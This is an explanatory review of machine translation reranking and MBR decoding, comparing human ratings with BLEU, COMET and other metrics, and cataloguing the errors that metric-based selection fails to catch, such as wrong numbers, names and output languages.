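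Professional translators rated 300 sentences per dataset, none longer than 30 words, from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (same meaning, and natural). They saw the competing translations side by side in random order. For the two large models, a second group of professionals also marked errors using MQM, scored here so that higher is better. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than beam search (p < 0.05).

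| Large models | COMET | BLEU | Rating (1–5) | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Beam search | 0.5795 | 36.01 | 4.28 | 95.66 |
| QE reranking | 0.6012 | 29.83 | 4.19 | 93.47 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.6276 | 34.26 | 4.33 | 96.20 |
| MBR decoding | 0.6359 | 33.04 | 4.27 | 94.38 |
| Two-stage | 0.6418 | 34.20 | 4.30 | 95.44 |
| Human reference | – | – | 4.51 | 97.04 |
| **English–Russian** | | | | |
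| Beam search | 0.5361 | 23.86 | 3.62 | 79.78 |
| QE reranking | 0.6207 | 20.32 | 3.25 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.6441 | 22.42 | 3.65 | 85.97* |
| MBR decoding | 0.6242 | 23.67 | 3.66 | 83.65 |
| Two-stage | 0.6736 | 23.21 | 3.72* | 86.78* |
| Human reference | – | – | 4.07 | 99.30 |

| Small models | En–De COMET | En–De BLEU | En–De rating | En–Fr COMET | En–Fr BLEU | En–Fr rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
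| Beam search | 0.3028 | 29.12 | 3.68 | 0.4809 | 38.12 | 3.92 |
| QE reranking | 0.4071 | 27.38 | 3.67 | 0.5553 | 35.59 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.4721 | 30.16 | 3.90* | 0.6392 | 38.60 | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 0.4480 | 29.43 | 3.79* | 0.6127 | 37.77 | 4.05* |
| Two-stage | 0.5005 | 29.46 | 3.83* | 0.6610 | 38.33 | 4.09* |

QE reranking raised COMET and lowered the human rating on all four datasets, though on one the rating fell by only 0.01. With the large models, it increased major errors in German from 139 to 204 and critical errors in Russian from 49 to 80. The study reports significance only for improvements, so it doesn't establish that any one of these declines in quality was more than chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because both kinds of human evaluation agree for both large models, and the Google group found the same thing with another translation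 model and other raters.

The other three rules did better, but not everywhere. With the large German model, no rule was significantly better than beam search, although the paper's abstract says that quality-aware decoding consistently beats beam search according to human assessments. MBR decoding with that model was slightly worse on both human measures, and the two-stage rule was slightly worse on MQM. On Russian, the two-stage rule was significantly better on both measures, and tuned reranking was significantly better only on MQM. Both rules roughly halved the number of wrong word choices. With the small models, all three rules that used COMET were significantly better than beam search.

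One likely reason for the difference is that beam search left less room for improvement on German than on Russian. The large model's translations were within 1.4 MQM points of the human reference on German but almost 20 points behind on Russian.

Selection helped the small models but hurt the weaker model in the Google study, perhaps because the candidate pools differed. For the small models, Fernandes and colleagues reranked a list from beam search, which contains few outlandish translations, whereas the Google group drew 1,000 plain samples from a weak model. The studies also used different metrics, training data and raters, so this is only a plausible explanation.

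### Why COMET-QE failed alone and a weighted set succeeded

QE reranking and tuned reranking chose from the same 200 candidates, so the pool contained translations that people preferred to COMET-QE's picks. The problem was how COMET-QE selected translations, not which candidates were available.

On every dataset, each of the four QE metrics used alone gave lower COMET and lower BLEU than the weighted set, so the problem was not just the choice of COMET-QE. The COMET result is unsurprising, because Fernandes and colleagues tuned the weights to maximise COMET. They did not tune these weights for BLEU, so the BLEU result is better evidence that the combination improved on its members, though on Russian the margin over the best single metric was tiny (22.42 to 22.39). Of the translations selected by a single QE metric, people rated only those chosen by COMET-QE.

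The extra QE metrics, the translation model's log-probability and the tuning against references could each explain this. The study changed all three at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Each has a plausible explanation. A candidate that exploits a flaw in one metric may get an ordinary score from the others. Ensembles of metrics rely on the same idea. Tuning against references can reduce the weight of a metric whose top-scoring candidates don't resemble good translations. Log-probability can lower the score of a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

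The last of these has some indirect support. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, had professional translators annotate 3,415 outputs of a German–English model and found 294 hallucinations, which are translations with content detached from the source or with erroneous repetitions. In one, a sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and breathing deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." COMET-QE missed nearly all the hallucinations that were completely detached from the source, which is consistent with the unrelated sentences that the Google group found among its choices. The translation model's log-probability, divided by the length of the translation, detected hallucinations about as well as COMET did with a human reference. This suggests that adding log-probability helps catch errors that COMET-QE misses.

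In the same study, COMET-QE was used to select from 10 new candidates for each of 200 translations that log-probability had flagged. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and COMET-QE selected better translations than log-probability did. So a metric that misses hallucinations can still be useful for selection. The small pool may have helped, since it gives rare flaws less chance to appear. Improvement was also easier because the original translations were already suspect.

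Freitag and colleagues conjecture instead that MBR decoding did better than QE reranking in their experiments because comparing the samples with each other is a safety mechanism, which QE reranking lacks. The ratings are consistent with this. In both studies, raters scored MBR decoding with a neural metric trained on human ratings higher than reranking with COMET-QE on every dataset where they compared the two. But the two methods also used different metrics in these comparisons, and different pool sizes in those of Fernandes and colleagues. Any protection that agreement among samples gives wasn't enough for the Google group's small model, presumably because too many of its samples were bad.

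### What a falling BLEU score means

On English–German, QE reranking lowered BLEU from 36.01 to 29.83. The drop could mean that selection made the translations worse, or that selection with COMET-QE found good translations whose wording gets a low BLEU score.

The second reading is plausible because BLEU is a weak measure of translation quality. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics by their agreement with expert ratings, and BLEU came last among the 13 that use references. In the Google group's English–German table, the human translation has a lower BLEU score than beam search (31.5 against 34.3) but less than a fifth of its error points. Measuring overlap with a reference favours the most common wording, which beam search tends to produce. Human translators vary much more, so two good translations of the same text may share few phrases.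 MBR decoding with BLEURT also moved away from the common wording. Measured against beam search's outputs, its outputs had a BLEU score of only 39.8, compared with 77.0 for those chosen with BLEU.

Some of the fall may also be unrelated to neural metrics. When Fernandes and colleagues ran MBR decoding on the large German model with BLEU itself as the selection metric, BLEU still dropped by about a point, to 34.94. Selecting from nucleus samples instead of using beam search seems to have lowered BLEU by that much on its own.

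A fall in BLEU does not by itself show whether selection has made the translations worse. In the Google experiments, MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 lowered BLEU by 8.9 points for the large model and by 10.4 for the small one on the same test set. The human rating, however, rose by 0.20 for the large model and dropped by 0.76 for the small one.

The results of Fernandes and colleagues allow a slightly larger count, with four selection rules on four datasets, each compared with beam search:

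| Change in BLEU | Comparisons | Human rating rose | Human rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU rose | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| BLEU fell | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The human rating rose whenever BLEU rose, but when BLEU fell, the rating was about as likely to rise as fall. COMET rose in all 16 comparisons and matched the direction of the rating in 11, while BLEU matched it in 10. All four COMET-QE results moved in the direction BLEU indicated. These counts are only a rough guide, because some of the differences are as small as 0.01 and the comparisons share datasets and baselines. They still show a gap in the argument from BLEU's poor record. BLEU may be less accurate in general, but COMET loses much of its advantage once a system selects by COMET or a closely related metric.

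Human ratings can settle the matter because raters judge each translation by its meaning and don't penalize different wording if it is correct. But the ratings must cover enough sentences and use a sensitive enough procedure. For example, tuned reranking on Russian gained a negligible 0.03 on the 1-to-5 scale but showed a large and significant improvement under MQM.

A metric that is poor at evaluating translations can still be decent at selecting them. For the WMT22 metrics task, the organisers added MBR outputs selected with BLEU, COMET and BLEURT from 256 plain samples per sentence. On English–German, BLEU's selections had the fewest error points (0.96, against 1.08 for COMET and 1.11 for BLEURT), and on English–Russian they had fewer than COMET's (1.85 against 2.10). On Chinese–English, BLEURT was best at 2.51 and BLEU worst at 3.00. There was no beam search output from the same models,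 so it is unclear whether any of the three metrics improved on it. BLEU may have done well because it tends to select translations close to what beam search would produce, which limits how much it can worsen or improve the output.

The disagreement between BLEU and neural metrics persists with large language models. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and selected among them with CometKiwi. Averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF rose until the pool reached about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, while the neural metrics kept rising.

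For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators scored 50 segments per model size under ESA. Selecting from 1,024 candidates raised the score at every size, from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. With selection, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.8, about the same as a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter model. A smaller model with selection never scored higher than a larger one on BLEU or chrF. Tan and colleagues conclude that lexical metrics may underestimate what selection achieves.

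The ratings support that conclusion about the ranking of models, but they don't explain the slight decline in BLEU. Annotators saw only the outputs for 1 and 1,024 candidates, and quality could have peaked anywhere in between. The comparison also favors selection, because its baseline is one random sample rather than greedy decoding or beam search.

On English–Icelandic, Tan and colleagues found that as the pool of candidates grew, chrF fell substantially for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose steadily. The lexical metrics were right in this case, because the models often produced text that mixed Icelandic with other languages, and CometKiwi gave some of it high scores. For one sentence about the oversight of jails, the top-scoring candidate out of four was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.31, while the top-scoring candidate out of 1,024 was almost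 entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

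## The translation errors that metrics miss and selection finds

The Chinese sentence that CometKiwi rated highly as an Icelandic translation turned up because selection searched 1,024 candidates for the highest score. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) uses this effect to find flaws in metrics. If a metric hardly penalizes some kind of error, selecting with it won't keep the error out, so the error should be more common in the selected translations than in beam search output or in translations selected with a more sensitive metric. Researchers can discover the flaw by reading the output, without guessing in advance what to test.

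### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich trained a German–English and an English–German model on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 100 plain samples and ran MBR decoding on them with BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of COMET. The 2020 version of COMET was trained on ratings between 0 and 100, and the 2021 version on MQM scores.

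A reading of the results showed that COMET often selected translations with the wrong number or name, even when most of the 100 samples had the right one. For example, one German sentence says that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. The translation selected with chrF++ kept the year, but the one selected with COMET changed it to 1980.

To measure this, they used a script that compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human reference. The F1 scores below fall when a number or name is missing or when an extra one appears.

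| Output | Numbers, De–En | Numbers, En–De | Names, De–En | Names, En–De |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
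| MBR with COMET (2020), retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Even human translations score below 100, partly because the script counts "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the flagged numbers by hand. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 COMET. The evidence on names is weaker because the manual check covered only numbers and the 2020 COMET did about as well as BLEU on German–English names.

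The 2021 version did so badly partly because MBR decoding gave it machine translations as references. Picking the sample closest to two human references instead raised its number scores to 91.4 and 86.0. The 2020 version's scores barely changed (90.8 and 88.8), so its problem with numbers doesn't come from poor references.

### How little a wrong number costs

A second experiment measured the size of the penalty. Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, made one small change to it, and recorded how far its MBR score fell while the 100 samples stayed the same. They added, deleted or replaced one digit in a number or one letter in a name, or replaced the whole number or name. For comparison, they made the same changes to ordinary nouns. They then repeated the test with beam search output as the text to change and two human translations as the references. The average drops in the 2020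 COMET's score were:

| What they changed | Samples as references | Human translations as references |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| A name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| An ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

COMET penalizes a wrong number, but the penalty is often too small to determine which candidate is selected. Replacing the human translation with a second, independent one changed the score by an average of 0.111, up or down. Ordinary differences between two human translations therefore affect the score about three times as much as a wrong number does, and a candidate with the wrong year can easily be selected for its wording.

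A name's small share of a sentence can't be the main reason metrics miss wrong names here, though *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), a study of English–Korean translation, suggests it is why BLEU and COMET miss them. Replacing a whole noun, which is also a small part of a sentence, lowered the score by 0.32 to 0.35, while replacing a whole name lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12 and a whole number by 0.04 to 0.06. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect the cause is the multilingual language model inside COMET, which may represent different numbers, or different rare words such as names, in nearly the same way.

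An error that the metric barely penalises is less dangerous than the invented flaw in the earlier example, which raised the score a lot. If a metric ignored numbers, and wrong numbers were no more common in well-worded candidates than in others, they would appear in the output about as often as in the pool, whatever the pool's size. The study compares the selected translations with beam search output, not with random samples, so it doesn't show whether COMET merely failed to penalise wrong numbers or gave higher scores to candidates that contained them.

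### Retraining COMET on synthetic errors

COMET's training data may have contained too few wrong numbers and names for the metric to learn how serious these errors are. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich took machine translations with human ratings, inserted errors like those above, and lowered the ratings by a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. They added about 61,000 of these examples to 640,000 ordinary ones and retrained the 2020 version of COMET.

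The smallest penalty changed little. With the largest, the average score drop for a changed number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, above the 0.337 for a changed noun. Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a single letter in a noun.

This tenfold increase in sensitivity improved the selected translations only modestly, as the last row of the F1 table shows. The retrained COMET did not beat both BLEU and chrF++ in any column. Raising the share of synthetic examples above 10% made the metric less sensitive to these errors again, perhaps because it then had too few correct examples for contrast.

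As a side effect, the retrained metric penalized a wrong number more heavily than no translation at all in German–English. The penalty for leaving the whole sentence in German fell from 0.593 to 0.306, while the penalty for replacing one number rose to 0.547. The metric's correlation with human ratings of whole systems, the usual test of a metric, differed from the original's by only 0.006 on average, too little to reveal either the improvement or the damage.

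### A mistranslation that two metrics preferred

The Chinese sentence about the unshipped order is a different kind of failure, because here the metric gave the wrong translation a better score than the greedy one. Kovacs and colleagues report that MBR decoding with XCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET, selected the same out-of-stock version as MetricX. Of its 11 error points, 10 were for accuracy, the equivalent of two major errors. They scored several translations of the sentence with five metrics, using a human reference where the metric needs one. (For human error points, MetricX and MetricX-QE, lower is better.)

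| Translation | Human error points | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Selected with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL (out of stock) | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Selected with MetricX-QE | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Selected with CometKiwi23-XXL | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

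Kovacs and colleagues suggest a cause for errors like this. The version of MetricX they used compares a candidate with a reference and does not use the source. In MBR decoding, if many of the stand-in references contain the same invented detail, a candidate scores higher when it contains that detail too.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose that a share *s* of the pool contains the error and the rest are right on that point. The metric takes off *d* whenever a candidate and its stand-in reference disagree about it. A correct candidate then loses *ds* on average, and an incorrect one loses *d*(1 − *s*). If the incorrect candidate's wording earns it *b* more than the correct one's, it wins when

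$$b > d(1 - 2s)$$

If more than half the pool shares the error, the right-hand side is negative and the error is an advantage. If only a few candidates share it, one of them can still be selected when *d* is small, as with the wrong numbers under COMET.

But a shared hallucination can't fully explain the seller sentence. XCOMET-XXL takes the source as input and still led to the same choice. Both metrics also gave the wrong version their best score when they compared it with the human reference, and that score doesn't depend on the other candidates.

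The metrics also barely distinguished between the translations. XCOMET-XXL gave every translation in the comparison between 0.997 and 1.000, so a few thousandths determined which one ranked first. MetricX scored the wrong version and a flawless one only 0.005 apart. Missing context probably contributed. The source sentence says only "not yet", and the question about shipping is in the previous sentence, which the human rater could read. The metrics scored each sentence alone, and without the question, "not in stock yet" is a possible guess.

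The other three metrics scored the wrong version below the greedy translation, but that doesn't prove they detected the error. COMET-22 gave both the wrong version and a flawless translation 0.68. Evidence of detection is strongest for CometKiwi23-XXL, which gave the wrong version its lowest score.

Metrics that read the source differ in how much they use it. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. A wrong source lowered the COMET score by 0.04, and a wrong reference lowered it by 0.44. For XCOMET-XXL the drops were 0.41 and 0.61, and for a MetricX-24 model that reads both the source and the reference, the error score rose by 9.2 and 12.4 points. The claim that metrics ignore the source therefore fits the older COMET much better than the two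 newer metrics. But an unrelated source is far easier to detect than one invented detail, so a metric that does well on this test might still miss the seller error.

### Which of COMET's other flaws affect selection

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects a range of odd behaviours and describes MBR decoding as an automatic way to exploit a metric's biases. Selection can exploit a bias only if it affects some candidates in the pool more than others and the favoured candidate can outscore the best of the rest.

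Some of the flaws fail the first condition. Human ratings in COMET's training data average 0.51 for some language pairs and 0.91 for others, and its scores partly reflect such differences. This makes scores for different language pairs hard to compare, but it should have little effect on selection, because every candidate for a sentence is in the same language pair. (Output in the wrong language is the exception.)

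Empty output almost always fails the second condition. COMET-22 gave empty translations average scores of 0.32 to 0.39, although they deserve zero, while an ordinary system scored 0.80 to 0.86. For any language pair, an empty line outscored that system's translation in at most 6 of about 2,000 sentences. CometKiwi did worse on German–English, where it scored the empty line higher in 8 of 550 sentences. In reranking, an empty candidate would have to outscore every other candidate in the pool, which should be rarer still.

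Output in the wrong language is more serious. For English–Ukrainian, Zouhar and colleagues replaced a system's translations with others and compared the average COMET-22 scores:

| Output scored as a Ukrainian translation | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian translation | 0.832 |
| Russian translation | 0.807 |
| Chinese translation | 0.540 |
| Unrelated Ukrainian sentence | 0.472 |
| Empty | 0.329 |

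A correct translation into Russian scores only 0.025 lower, so it could easily beat a mediocre Ukrainian one. CometKiwi's only inputs are the source and the translation, so it has no information about which language the user wanted. A model trained for a single language pair will rarely produce candidates in the wrong language, but the Icelandic results show that a large language model may. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identification program and giving output in the wrong language a score of zero.

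Running the metric with less precise arithmetic, a tempting shortcut because reranking requires many metric calls, can also do harm. Zouhar and colleagues found that 16-bit numbers made no meaningful difference to COMET. Their 8-bit version raised the average scores but cut the correlation with human ratings of individual translations from 0.274 to 0.109 for English–German and from 0.290 to 0.031 for English–Chinese. Selecting translations with the 8-bit version would mostly favor those that the metric scores too high by mistake.

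Length differs within almost every pool, so even a weak length bias can affect many choices. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,759 pairs of translations of the same passage, one longer than the other, that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would rate the shorter one higher half the time. The QE version of MetricX-24 did so 56.4% of the time for translations from English and 51.9% for translations into English. The corresponding figures for CometKiwi were 50.4% and 60.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to mark errors, had the opposite bias, rating the shorter version higher only 40.6% and 42.2% of the time. The passages were at least 200 tokens long, so the bias may differ for single sentences.

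### Whether newer metrics still have these gaps

Metric developers have worked on the cruder failures. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested metrics on 68 kinds of accuracy problem and advised developers to give the source text more weight. *ACES* (2023) found that metrics still gave it too little. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes training on artificial examples of bad output, including empty translations, fluent but unrelated sentences, translations with parts missing, and duplicated text. The previous version had used artificial examples only for empty translations and exact copies of the reference.

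Newer metrics appear to detect missing text fairly well but still fail to catch small factual errors. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) made 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by a single error. COMET, XCOMET and MetricX-24 all penalized missing subjects and objects, but no metric reliably penalized a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke". MetricX-24 did best overall, yet it failed to penalize output in modern Chinese instead of English. The test was hard because the metrics' training data included no Classical Chinese, and it did not cover the more recent MetricX-25.

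In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) put the errors into the reference instead. They scored each translation against a correct reference and an altered one, and counted how often the altered reference gave the higher score. This resembles MBR decoding, where many of the stand-in references contain mistakes. A reference with one wrong name gave the higher score for 38% of segments with XCOMET-XXL and 30% with MetricX-24. A reference with many wrong names did so for 9% and 12%.

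The names may not be the only cause. The altered references raised chrF by 43 points on average, and chrF only measures overlapping characters and words, so a few changed names can't explain an increase that large. The altered references must also have been much closer in wording to the translations being tested. If so, similar wording often outweighs a wrong name. That would still be a problem for MBR decoding, because candidates from one model tend to share most of their wording.

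Neural metrics also remain weak at detecting the wrong language. When Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, MetricX-24's score worsened by only 0.78 points on average, compared with 7.11 when they used a neighbouring sentence in the right language. XCOMET-XXL gave a better score with the wrong-language reference in 12% of segments and MetricX-24 in 14%, while chrF almost never did.

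## How well a metric separates candidates for the same sentence

A metric's reputation depends largely on how well it ranks whole systems. At WMT, a metric scores every sentence a system translated, and the organisers average the scores and compare the resulting order of systems with the order from human ratings. Reranking instead uses the metric to choose between translations of one sentence, and a metric that ranks systems well can still do this poorly.

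Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a metric's error on each translation has a standard deviation of 1, errors on different translations are independent, and system A's translation of every sentence is 0.2 better than system B's. Over 1,000 sentences, the error in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/1000), or about 0.045, so the metric almost never ranks the systems wrongly. For a single sentence, the standard deviation is √2, so the metric gives the better translation the higher score only 56% of the time.

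*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) already noted this gap. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for individual segments (usually sentences or paragraphs).

Even segment-level figures can overstate how well a metric will rerank candidates. They usually pool translations of different sentences, so giving low scores to translations of difficult sentences improves a metric's figure but doesn't help it choose between candidates for the same sentence. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested the two abilities separately on English–German data from WMT 2023. They measured how well each metric's ranking matched the MQM ranking (Spearman correlation), first over all translations together, then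 among translations of the same source, and finally among translations of the same source when none had a major error.

| Metric | All translations | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 prompted to mark errors) | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

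BLEU ranks translations of the same source better than translations of different sources, probably because many of its errors affect all the candidates for a sentence alike. If the human reference has unusual wording, every candidate gets a low score, but their order may still be right. The neural metrics lose about a third of their correlation when all the translations come from one source, and much of the rest when those translations are all good.

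This can happen even if the metrics are no less accurate, because the real differences in quality also shrink. In the Gaussian model, a correlation of 0.7 drops to 0.44 if the spread of quality halves while the metric's errors stay the same size, and to 0.24 if the spread halves again. These figures are close to those in the table. For whole systems, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) similarly suggests that low correlations reflect how close the systems are in quality rather than how strong they are. It found that correlations among the best systems fell for some language pairs but rose for English–Chinese.

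A low correlation among good translations is also less harmful than it looks, because human raters give many of them the same score, and it doesn't matter which of two equally good translations the metric selects.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were the best at ranking systems. However, three simple reference-based metrics (YiSi, chrF and BERTScore) scored highest on the segment-level measure, which compared translations of the same source. The organisers found this surprising.

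In 2026 language models led on both measures, according to the WMT results reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's Hunyuan team. The segment-level measure was the correlation between the difference in two translations' metric scores and the difference in their human scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 without a reference. CometKiwi-22, which both Tan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used to select translations, reached 0.426, the lowest of the ten methods listed. chrF scored higher than CometKiwi-22, at 0.601, but it used a human reference.

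### Eight translations of the same paragraph

The most direct recent test of metrics as selectors comes from the University of Amsterdam's entry to WMT 2026, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). The team took about 200 English paragraphs per target language, Chinese and Russian, from the previous year's competition. For each paragraph, they randomly drew eight translations with human ESA ratings from up to 18 systems. They then compared QE metrics with language-model judges. Each judge evaluated two translations at a time and chose the better one or a tie. It evaluated each pair twice, once in each order, and the translations were ranked by their wins and losses.

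The main measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of translations ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, multiplied here by 100. Another measure was how often each method's first choice was the translation with the best human rating. Choosing at random among eight translations would find it 12.5% of the time.

| Method | τ, Chinese | Best found, Chinese | τ, Russian | Best found, Russian |
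|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 23.1 | 17.7% | 30.8 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 20.8 | 19.7% | 30.8 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without reasoning | 16.7 | 21.7% | 22.4 | 29.5% |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 5.2 | 14.1% | 8.6 | about 12.5% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 11.0% |

Ignoring ties, the best metric ordered 52.6% of the Chinese pairs and 54.3% of the Russian pairs correctly, compared with 61.6% and 65.4% for the best judges. Wu and colleagues conclude that the metrics "completely fail" at this task, which is slightly too strong for the best one. Random rankings of eight translations, averaged over 200 paragraphs, would give a τ of 0 with a standard error of about 2 points. The best metric's τ of 8.6 for Russian is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although CometKiwi-22's scores could be.

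On Chinese, the judges lose most of their advantage when measured by how often they find the best translation, which is the measure closest to reranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest τ but found the best translation slightly less often than MetricX-24-XXL. With 198 paragraphs, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the Chinese results don't show which method finds the best translation more often. On Russian, the judges found the best translation about twice as often as any metric with an exact figure in the table, a difference far too large to be chance.

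Noisy human ratings lower all these numbers. The Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 source texts, translated between Chinese and English. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. On average, an annotator agreed with the final expert-revised ranking on only 54.7% of pairs, and the best one agreed on 61.3%, even though the ranking was based partly on the annotators' scores. No method could reach a τ of 100 against ratings this noisy. The noise doesn't explain why the judges beat the metrics, because both were compared with the same ratings.

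The metrics' correlations are also far lower in the Amsterdam test than in the WMT 2023 data. CometKiwi-XXL had a Spearman correlation of 0.456 among translations of the same source in 2023, but only 0.069 on English–Chinese in the Amsterdam test. Better translation systems may account for part of the drop. The 2025 organisers also chose sources that they expected to be difficult, and had humans rate only the half of the inputs that the systems translated most differently. Length probably matters too, since CometKiwi accepts only 512 tokens of source and translation combined. But the English–German texts from 2023 were also paragraphs, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

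How well the results apply to reranking depends on the candidates. These eight translations came from different systems, while a real pool usually contains samples from one model. When the systems differ, a judge gets credit on every paragraph for telling a strong system's output from a weak one's, and language models are especially good at ranking systems. That advantage disappears when all the candidates come from one model. A judge may also prefer translations by related models. Agrawal and colleagues found that when GPT-4 marked errors, it often found none in its own translations where humans found some. The systems available in the Amsterdam data included GPT-4.1.

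The test also did not put the judges under heavy selection. Ordering eight translations correctly shows little about which one a judge would rank first among hundreds of samples from one model, where a rare flaw is much more likely to appear. Comparing every pair twice takes 56 calls for eight candidates and more than a million for 1,024, so heavy selection by this method would take a lot of computation. The team's own submission used eight candidates from each of two models, and the paper reports no human ratings of the selected translations.

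It is also unclear how much comparing translations in pairs contributed, because the judges were much larger models than the metrics. TransRubric, the Hunyuan team's own method, has a language model score each translation separately, and it reached 0.744 on the WMT 2026 segment-level measure, slightly above every official entry listed. A capable language model may therefore matter more than the pairwise format.

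### What larger pools add

A larger pool can help even when a metric orders candidates only slightly better than chance. In the Gaussian model, the expected quality of the selected candidate keeps rising as the pool grows, although each doubling adds less.

Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, observed this pattern with whole documents and paragraphs translated between English and Japanese. The texts averaged 138 tokens, and the pools held 2 to 32 candidates. Their best learned metric was SLIDE, which runs CometKiwi on overlapping or adjacent windows of a document and averages the results. Averaged across three translation systems, selecting with SLIDE raised BLEURT by 2.0 points with two candidates and by 5.1 with 32, and scores were still rising at that size. For documents of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the gain was only 2.3 points,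 perhaps because both the selecting and the judging metrics worked less well on long texts.

The paper lists the lack of human ratings as a limitation. The continued rise was in scores from BLEURT and other metrics, and translation quality may have stopped improving earlier. Metrics can disagree about whether selection helps, as they did for EAPrompt, a selecting metric that asks a language model to list a translation's errors and then adds them up. When EAPrompt selected translations from ALMA-7B, the score from a GPT-4.1-mini judge rose from 47.4 with no selection to 51.5 with 32 candidates, but COMET-22 rose slightly with two candidates and then fell to 71.3, below its starting point of 72.6.

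Mrozinski and colleagues found a likely cause in how EAPrompt scores translations. A nonsensical translation might receive just one major error, while a flawed but understandable one had more separate mistakes to count. Adding a "critical" category with a very large penalty helped, but the COMET-22 score still fell below its starting point with 32 candidates.

Tan and colleagues tested many more candidates, up to 1,024. On English–Chinese, most of the improvement came early. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, eight candidates provided 56% of the full XCOMET gain, 72% of the MetricX gain and 83% of the gain on ReMedy, a metric trained on human preferences between translations. The Gaussian model predicts 44%. The later candidates therefore added a smaller share of the gain than that model predicts, and their share was largest on XCOMET, which is related to the metric used for selection. A ceiling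 on the scores could also make the gains level off early, so this pattern isn't proof of overfitting.

Tan and colleagues found that spending the same computation on a larger model usually gave better metric scores than drawing a larger pool of candidates from a smaller one. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. With about 8 to 16 candidates, it beat a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter model on several neural metrics, using slightly less computation and about a quarter of the memory.

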